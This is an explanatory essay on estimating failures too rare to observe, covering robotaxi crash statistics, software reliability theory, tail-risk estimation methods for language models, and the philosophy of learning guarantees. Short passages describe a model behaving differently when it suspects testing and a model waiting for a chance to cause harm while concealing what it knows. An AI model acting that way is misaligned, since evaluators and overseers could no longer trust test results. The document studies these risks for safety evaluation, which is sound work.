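Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions by late August 2026, none of them Waymo's fault. In Dallas that month, a man died after an SUV knocked him into the path of a slowing Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). His death came after the June cutoff, and Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's comparison. That appears to leave two fatal collisions in the 271 million miles.

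Dropping these deaths on the grounds that Waymo did nothing wrong would be unfair, since the human rate also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. At the human rate, 3.0 deaths would be expected and two or fewer would occur 43% of the time, so the count is no evidence of an improvement.

It isn't evidence of a worse record either. When Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that its two fatal crashes gave it a higher death rate than American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles. Waymo's rate was then one fatal crash per 64 million miles. By June 2026, with apparently no more fatal crashes, it had fallen to one per 136 million.

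Raifman's comparison also counts miles inconsistently. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars. When a Waymo and a human driver collide, his calculation divides it by the Waymo's miles alone. Waymo reports an average of 1.8 vehicles per police-reported crash. If this held for fatal crashes too, and Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would be expected to be in about 5.3 fatal crashes. They would be in two or fewer 10% of the time, so a count that low would be weak evidence of an improvement.

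A 95% drop in serious crashes doesn't prove that deaths fell as much, although that is plausible. Both fatal crashes fit Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of the company's three serious crashes. Among human drivers, only a small share of serious crashes are fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

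Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, also limits its comparison to kinds of crash common enough to test.

More driving will help. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman used the rule of three to estimate that Waymo needed 300 million miles without a death. At the time, Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, and driving that far would have taken about 20 years. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, it would take less than a year and a half. Koopman now thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles in total, or almost ten years at the 2026 pace.

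### Even odds of surviving as long again

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software decades earlier. A common requirement for the most critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

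In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among the outputs. If three versions each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in 10¹² hours. But confirming independence at that level would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

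Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test implies about the future. Suppose that all failure rates seem equally plausible before the test. After n clean trials, a rate p keeps a weight proportional to e^(−pn), because that is the chance that a system with this rate would have passed. Averaging the chance of m more clean trials over these weights gives

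P(m more clean trials) = n / (n + m).

When m = n, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next million is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of none in the next billion is about 1 in a million.

The weak point is the assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible before any testing. It implies a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time. Few engineers would test such a system, and most know a good deal about a program before its first trial.

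### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian statisticians would combine that knowledge with the test results. But the calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify an opinion that detailed. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini and several colleagues helped develop, the engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

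Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, considered programs that might contain no faults. Suppose engineers are 50% sure that a program has no faults, and have no opinion on how often it fails if it does have them. After a test without failures, the chance that it runs as long again without failing is at least 83%, instead of 50%. The chance is lowest if a faulty program would fail at an intermediate rate, because one that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely will probably get through the next period too.

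This may suit a short program that shuts down a reactor, but not a large neural network, which nobody expects to be free of errors. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to self-driving cars, so that engineers need only some confidence that the car meets a strict target.

Suppose design reviews and simulations justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate.

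1. In the worst case, all of that 90% lies exactly at a tenth of the human rate, where a clean test is least likely for a car that meets the target.
2. The other 10% lies just above the human rate, where a car that is too dangerous has the best chance of passing by luck.
3. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, and about 76 million are enough.

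This is much less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But the engineers need 300 million miles if they start with only 50% confidence, and none if they start with 95%. The result therefore depends mostly on how well they can defend their starting confidence, which they can't check with a test too short to measure the death rate.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. According to Waymo, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but they are less informative about new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause, since human drivers caused all the crashes in the simulation.

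### Whether the test resembles use

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the deployment distribution D. Testers often break this assumption without noticing. If they write 1,000 prompts by making small changes to 50 originals, and the chatbot responds the same way to all versions of an original, they have effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.3%.

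Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for failing to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. It had also paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars entered flooded streets, and recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses. Waymo says the latest freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and a count of injuries leaves out failures like these until someone is hurt.

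The system in use must also be the one that passed the test. Waymo updates its software often, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes that cause serious injury per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a new version is no worse. Waymo drives that far in about a month. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, or about sixteen months, and another major update would probably arrive first.

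A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a repeated question is a new trial. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same questions, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If its mistakes are independent from one try to the next, that figure falls to about 86%.

A model that always fails the same questions can have the same single-try score as one whose mistakes are independent from try to try, so testers have to repeat each question to tell them apart. If mistakes are independent, a user who gets one correct answer cannot be sure that the next answer to the same question will be correct.

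A model that suspects it is being tested can also make the test sample unrepresentative, by behaving differently than it would in use.

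## Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a model passes a test of 1,000 prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Testers who record only passes and failures need more prompts to lower that limit. But a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so testers can also calculate how likely a bad answer was, even when the model gave a good one.

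A failure can be rare because almost nobody types the prompt that triggers it, even if the model responds badly to that prompt every time. It can also be rare because the model responds badly to a common prompt in perhaps only one in a million answers. Researchers have mostly estimated the probability of such a prompt and the probability of such an answer separately.

### Extending a trend to more prompts

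*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A test of 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 such probabilities, and the highest shows how close the model came to failing. The aim is to use them to forecast the highest probability among, say, 100,000 prompts.

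The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, the Gumbel pattern implies that for high scores

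ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although the riskiest of the 1,000 test prompts did so about once in 10,000 tries.

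To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one. In most experiments they calculated the probability that the model being tested would respond with one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

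Other settings used as few as 100 test prompts. Across all of them, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. This baseline had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the riskiest prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Most scores come from ordinary prompts, so the bell curve mainly describes those. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance.

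A model can also be risky even if each prompt has only a small chance of causing a failure, because those chances add up over many prompts. Forecasts of this combined risk made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. They looked only at substances for which no prompt in the small test produced the keyword more than half the time. They then forecast whether a larger set of prompts would contain one that did, and were right 75% of the time.

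The method assumes that the test prompts come from the deployment distribution D, so it does not cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores lie on the straight part of the curve. With only ten points, an unlucky sample can tilt the fitted line considerably. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use requires extending it by six.

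The line also doesn't account for kinds of prompt that the sample missed. A test of 900 prompts would almost certainly miss a kind that makes up one prompt in 50,000. If the model always fails on that kind, the ten highest scores in the test may look normal, but 90,000 prompts have an 83% chance of including at least one such failure.

Another way to extrapolate is to change the model instead of the number of prompts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes measuring the failure rate of "interpolated" versions of a model at settings where failures are common, then extending the trend to settings where they are rare. The trend is empirical and, according to the post, may not hold elsewhere.

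### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a given prompt, whatever the wording of the response. In the paper's method, *importance sampling*, the tester samples responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration with the same kind of weights that correct a biased sample. The weight of each harmful response is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses sampled.

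Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times. Five hundred direct samples would contain 0.05 harmful responses on average, and there would be a 95% chance of seeing none. If the altered model responds harmfully one time in five, 500 samples from it contain about 100 harmful responses. Each of these responses is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, so each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct rate, 1 in 10,000.

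In this ideal case the standard error is about 9% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need 1.25 million responses to reach the same precision. Real gains are smaller because the weights vary between responses. Angell and colleagues report that they matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

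That comparison is a weak check for the rarest failures. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful response on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts where direct sampling found no harmful response.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the altered model can produce every response that the original can. In practice, it must also produce each kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the harmful responses in the example are of two kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model produces one kind 20% of the time, but the other only once in 100,000 responses. More than 99% of the time, 500 samples contain none of the second kind, so the estimate is about half the true value, and nothing in the sample shows that it is too low. If one turns up, it has a weight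 of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, a hundred times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average over all possible samples correct.

Long responses make the weights less stable because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A 5% difference at each of 200 tokens compounds to a factor of about 17,000.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

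Before estimating anything, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A separate model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes affect these figures and all the estimates.

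They then had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in its original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

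An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats the same question from other users. Testers can measure many wordings and forecast the rest. If a fraction F of prompts have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the risk for the other 70% fairly accurately. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The result therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for requests on new subjects.

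### Down to one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues object that earlier methods need examples of the failure to build the altered model, and that collecting these examples can be as hard as the original problem. Their method uses a separate training signal instead of examples.

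They tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. With GPT-2, 128 samples were then enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs. Direct sampling takes ten million responses on average to produce one event of probability 10⁻⁷.

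Yang and colleagues report the error level that 95% of runs stay within, because an average can be misleading. A method can do well in every run researchers make and still make a huge error in another, as in the example with two kinds of harmful response.

### Splitting partial outputs

In *splitting*, the tester starts many responses, pauses them partway, and makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading toward a failure. This method doesn't require an altered model.

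*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with a fixed number of partial responses, each carrying a share of the total probability. Suppose there are 100, each with a weight of 0.01. After ten tokens, 98 look harmless and two look as if they might lead to a failure.

1. The tester puts the harmless and the promising responses into separate groups and gives each group 50 places.
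2. Fifty random copies of the promising responses share that group's total weight of 0.02, so each now has a weight of 0.0004. Fifty of the harmless ones share 0.98, so each has a weight of 0.0196.
3. The original model continues all 100 responses, and the tester can regroup them again later.
4. If five of the promising ones end in a failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

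A hundred direct samples would contain 0.2 failures on average, too few to estimate the failure rate. Splitting produced five failures, although responses that share a beginning provide less information than independent ones. The estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, because copying preserves each group's total weight and the original model writes every continuation.

The estimate's precision depends on how well the method recognizes beginnings that are likely to lead to a failure. Liu and colleagues had a small model, TinyStories-33M, continue a children's story, and estimated how often the continuation was toxic. About a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each estimate 40 times, using 14,336 samples each time. The table shows how many direct samples each of these samples was worth.

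| Method | Direct samples per sample |
|---|---|
| Splitting, guided by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score | 2.2 |
| Splitting, guided by the toxicity score alone | 0.38 |
| Splitting, with random groups | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 0.6 |

The last figure follows from the spread of the importance-sampling estimates that Liu and colleagues report. Only the best-guided versions of splitting clearly beat direct sampling, and even their estimates typically varied by more than the probability being estimated. The toxicity score works badly alone because a story's first few words rarely contain anything toxic. The model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) can indicate earlier whether the story is likely to become toxic.

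Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Splitting came closer to the reference value than importance sampling in all three reported categories. For disinformation, the reference value was 2.59%, while splitting estimated 2.23% and importance sampling 1.79%. But these failures are not very rare, since 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 of them.

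A clearer advantage of splitting is that testers can reuse the samples if they change the definition of failure. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 29 × 10⁻⁵. Reusing the samples from splitting gave estimates within 15% of the new value. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model's failures were mostly of the original kind and rarely of the milder kind.

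Splitting also needs failures that come in degrees. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that may or may not issue a combination of commands that deletes important data. This yes-or-no definition doesn't show which unfinished attempts are getting close to failure. The ideal guide would be the probability of failure given everything written so far, but at the start of a response, that is the probability the tester is trying to estimate.

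No one has compared the two 2026 methods directly. Yang and colleagues' 800-fold gain and Liu and colleagues' roughly twofold gain come from different models and events, and checking for particular tokens is much simpler than judging whether a story is toxic.

### Probabilities for prompts that nobody types

Testers can also apply splitting to prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model write excessively long responses or repeat itself. They started with random prompts, kept the ones with the most extreme responses, and made small random changes to these to get new prompts with responses at least as extreme. Suppose each round keeps the top tenth. If 20% of the prompts produce responses beyond the chosen limit after three rounds, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so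 is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

This method requires only a model's responses, so it also works for models whose internals are secret. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open-weight models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts per estimate.

Liu and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and let the response vary, whereas Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt and have the model always choose the most probable next token. Eshra and colleagues therefore need a distribution of prompts that a computer can sample from and adjust in small steps. They construct one by using a separate language model to turn random numbers into tokens.

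Few users would type such prompts, and the probabilities change considerably when a different language model constructs them. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users will see the behavior. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but a developer who wants to know how many of next month's responses will run too long would still need prompts from D.

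### Reading the probability from the model's internals

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce a failure before they can estimate how common failures are. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of failure from the network's structure, without having to produce any failures.

The calculation starts with the network's parameters, a mathematically specified distribution of inputs, and a program, called a "catastrophe detector", that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector flags an output only when 20 features of the network are active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling.

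ARC's simplest general method treats the detector as the last layers of the network. It summarizes the inputs by their averages and by how they vary together, then computes the same summary for the activations of each layer in turn. The summary of the final layer gives the probability that the detector reacts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested related ideas on transformers, the standard design for language models. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random sequences of independent tokens. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token as most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

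The main method based on the model's internals, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. Suppose the model outputs the target token only if both parts are favorable, and each part is independently favorable for one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs has about ten favorable examples of each part, but only a 1% chance of containing an input with both. Recombining every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, about 100 of which are favorable in both parts, so the estimated probability is one in a million.

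This is correct only if the parts are independent. If a favorable first part makes a favorable second part ten times as likely, the true probability is 1 in 100,000. The sample would probably not reveal the connection, since it would still have only about a 10% chance of including an input with both favorable parts.

Wu and Hilton compared this with importance sampling that searches for inputs likely to produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, though both methods did better than direct sampling.

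### Scoring an estimate near zero

That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. As with the missing mass, an estimate can be off by a tiny amount and still be a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore used a measure that depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p, called the Itakura–Saito loss:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6, and one 100 times too low has a loss of 94. The loss is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero.

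Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those true probabilities in practice, because they are what the methods are supposed to estimate.

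One paper proposes a loss that stays finite when the estimated probability is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It also introduces a method that applies splitting to activations instead of text. The method starts from activations that typical inputs produce, keeps those closest to making the model output the target token, alters them slightly, and repeats the process. This reduces the number of zero estimates, but the method may count activations that no text could produce.

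When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, so it beat the new method when the loss penalized underestimates heavily. On the balanced loss, it was also the best of the older methods for the two-layer model, ahead of importance sampling. The original ranking may therefore be partly due to Wu and Hilton's adjustment.

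The appropriate loss depends on the use. An auditor looking for possible disasters may prefer a method that errs on the high side, while a company deciding which of a thousand warnings to investigate may not. The comparison is also noisy for the rarest tokens. 4.3 billion inputs produce a token with probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times, so its "true" value has a standard error of almost 50%.

### Whether ARC's aim is feasible

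One general reason for doubt is that accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program outputs "yes" is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it for every program.

ARC replies that estimates can be useful without being accurate for every program. Its example is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment of true and false satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8. Treating 50 such clauses as independent gives (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.13%, for the whole formula. This estimate is right on average for formulas with randomly chosen clauses, though it may be wrong for a particular formula.

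The estimate could be far too low if someone chose the formula because many assignments satisfy it. A trained network is also the result of selection, so ARC hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it alongside training, using the same information that shaped the network.

ARC also describes serious flaws in its layer-by-layer method. Suppose one layer computes a complicated property that half of all inputs have, and a later layer computes the same property again and checks that the results agree. The results always agree, but the method's summary of the first layer is too crude to show how the result depends on the input. The method therefore treats the two results as independent and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

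Estimating the probability of a rare failure from a network's activations is difficult. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the network's N possible inputs causes a catastrophe and a 50% chance that none does, and that finding out which is the case is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of the probability that a randomly chosen input causes a catastrophe is then 1/(2N). A method that considers only activations that real inputs can produce has to estimate zero unless it finds the catastrophic input. A method that also allows activations that no input can produce can give the sensible estimate here, but may be badly wrong about a network that checks its own activations for consistency.

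A former ARC researcher argues in the LessWrong post *Low Probability Estimation* that estimating the probability of such rare failures may be impossible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the researcher sees no way to add up their probabilities.

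The post also points out that some of the necessary information is not in the network. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and how much more often depends on the people who write them.

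According to the post, ARC usually answers that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If a model waits for an opportunity to cause harm, it must have some idea of how likely that opportunity is, and the estimate could draw on the same information. In its own document, ARC adds that a rough figure might be enough, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe would do so far more often than a harmless model would by accident.

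The researcher replies that a year at ARC was not enough to learn what "as good as the model's own knowledge" means. If it means extracting a probability that the model explicitly uses in its plans, the problem is to recover information the model may conceal. ARC had worked on that problem before, and tracking distributions through the model's layers does not obviously help with it. This objection is strong because ARC's answer to both the computational and the practical difficulties depends on that standard.

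Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 result by Wilson Wu and others showing that, for wide networks with random parameters, calculating from the parameters can be more efficient than sampling, including for some rare events. Nobody has shown the same for trained networks, which have much more structure. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk given a year after the experiments with Wu, Hilton (2025) still considered methods that examine a model's internals more promising than those that only observe its outputs.

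The former ARC researcher is more hopeful about using the estimates in training. A red team would look for distributions of inputs with a high estimated risk, without having to find an input that causes a failure, and developers would train the model to lower the estimate. The estimate would have to be reliable enough that lowering it also reduced the danger, though it would not need to be a true probability. Even then, training would hardly affect a model that fails only in response to a signal too improbable to appear in any distribution the red team constructs.

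## What the guarantees justify believing

Developers have to decide whether to release a system long before anyone can calculate its rarest failures. With a PAC guarantee, they might know that their training procedure has at least a 95% probability of producing a system whose true error is at most 1%. That probability is over random draws of the training data, so it doesn't follow that the particular system they trained has a 95% chance of meeting the 1% bound.

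### The 95% describes the procedure

Suppose a learner has narrowed its choice to the correct mammal rule and the live-birth rule, but doesn't know which is correct. The rules disagree only about platypuses and echidnas, which make up 1% of D, and the user considers a true error of 1% too high. The learner draws 299 labeled animals. If any of them is a platypus or an echidna, its label shows which rule is correct. Otherwise the learner picks the live-birth rule.

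A sample of this size misses both species about 5% of the time, so whichever rule is correct, the learner picks a bad one with probability at most 5%, which is δ. That figure applies only before anyone looks at the sample. If the sample contains either species, the chosen rule is certainly right. If it contains neither, it gives no information about which rule is correct, and the chance that the chosen rule is bad depends on what a person already believed. It might be 50% for someone who has no idea whether such animals count as mammals, and close to 100% for a zoologist.

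A person needs a *prior*, a probability assigned before seeing the data, to calculate the probability that a particular rule is bad. The abstract of *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction* contrasts methods that start from a known, subjective probability distribution with learning theory, which assumes an objective distribution that nobody knows. Learning theory doesn't need a prior, but its probabilities then apply only to the procedure for choosing a rule.

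A prior can change the conclusion considerably. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, while a perfect system always passes. A clean test therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the perfect system by 20. If nine in ten of a developer's systems are perfect and the rest fail 1% of the time, a system that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being faulty. If only one in ten is perfect, the chance is 31%.

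In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos warns against taking a PAC bound to mean that a rule probably generalizes because it fits a particular training sample. Suppose an engineer tries the same class H on 1,000 problems, each time with enough examples for δ = 5%. H contains a perfect rule for ten of the problems and no acceptable rule for the other 990. In the worst case, a bad rule fits by luck in about 50 of those 990. The engineer then has about 60 rules with no training errors, and about 50 of them are bad.

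Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts that such guarantees justify using a method, but points out that justifying a belief about the chosen rule takes a further step. One option, in the style of the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the rule is good or something improbable has happened. Another, in the style of Jerzy Neyman, is to make no claim about this rule and follow a policy of trusting such results, because they are seldom wrong. In the platypus example, the Fisher-style argument fails for anyone who checks the sample, since they can see that the improbable thing has happened. The Neyman-style policy is still seldom wrong, but someone who notices the gap in the sample would do better to draw more animals.

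Philosophers have argued about this step since the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni brought the theory to their attention in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, Strevens (2009) objected that learning theory justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. On that view, we could tell an air traveler only that the aerodynamic theory behind the plane's design came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth, not that there is good reason to believe the theory.

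In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) reply that the data, together with the features of a new case, do support the classification the method recommends. This is reasonable when the data bear on the choice between rules. But the learner above recommends the live-birth rule even when its sample gives no reason to prefer it, so a recommendation from a reliable method is not always evidence.

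### Hume's problem

A person who relies on a trained system also assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. David Hume questioned this kind of assumption in 1739. In his example, bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next piece to nourish them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma.

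1. The inference from past bread to future bread presupposes that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Pure reasoning cannot prove this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction.
3. Experience cannot establish it either. Arguing that nature will stay uniform because it always has been assumes the very thing in question.

Hume expected people to keep making such inferences. He attributed them to habit, which he thought might be less prone to error than reasoning.

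Valiant answers by replacing the uniformity of nature with the two narrower assumptions from the urn, a fixed D and labels that follow a learnable regularity. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PAC learning as enough progress on the problem that anyone interested in induction should study it. But Hume's dilemma applies to both assumptions. Neither is a logical truth, and the past success of learning supports them only if the future resembles the past. People can therefore use Valiant's result to draw conclusions if the assumptions hold, but not to determine whether they hold.

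Even if D is fixed, no method beats guessing on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible labelings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that treating all labelings as equally probable amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class H that the user chooses. It is reasonable to ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible given H. By that standard, choosing the rule with the lowest training error is better than choosing the one with the highest.

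This justifies the algorithm but not the choice of H. Sterkenburg's earlier *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that much modern philosophy of science treats the search for an ultimate justification as a dead end and instead studies how to learn more from what one already knows. Domingos similarly calls induction a "knowledge lever" because it turns a little knowledge into a lot but needs some to start with. The guarantee for a trained system is therefore only as credible as the reasons for believing its assumptions.

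### Objections to learning theory as an answer

In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) propose judging a method of inference by how likely its conclusions are to be correct. Learning theory can assess this likelihood mathematically. Many philosophers had held instead that people justify their methods by adjusting methods and beliefs until the two agree, but Harman and Kulkarni object that the results of such adjustment are fragile and unreliable.

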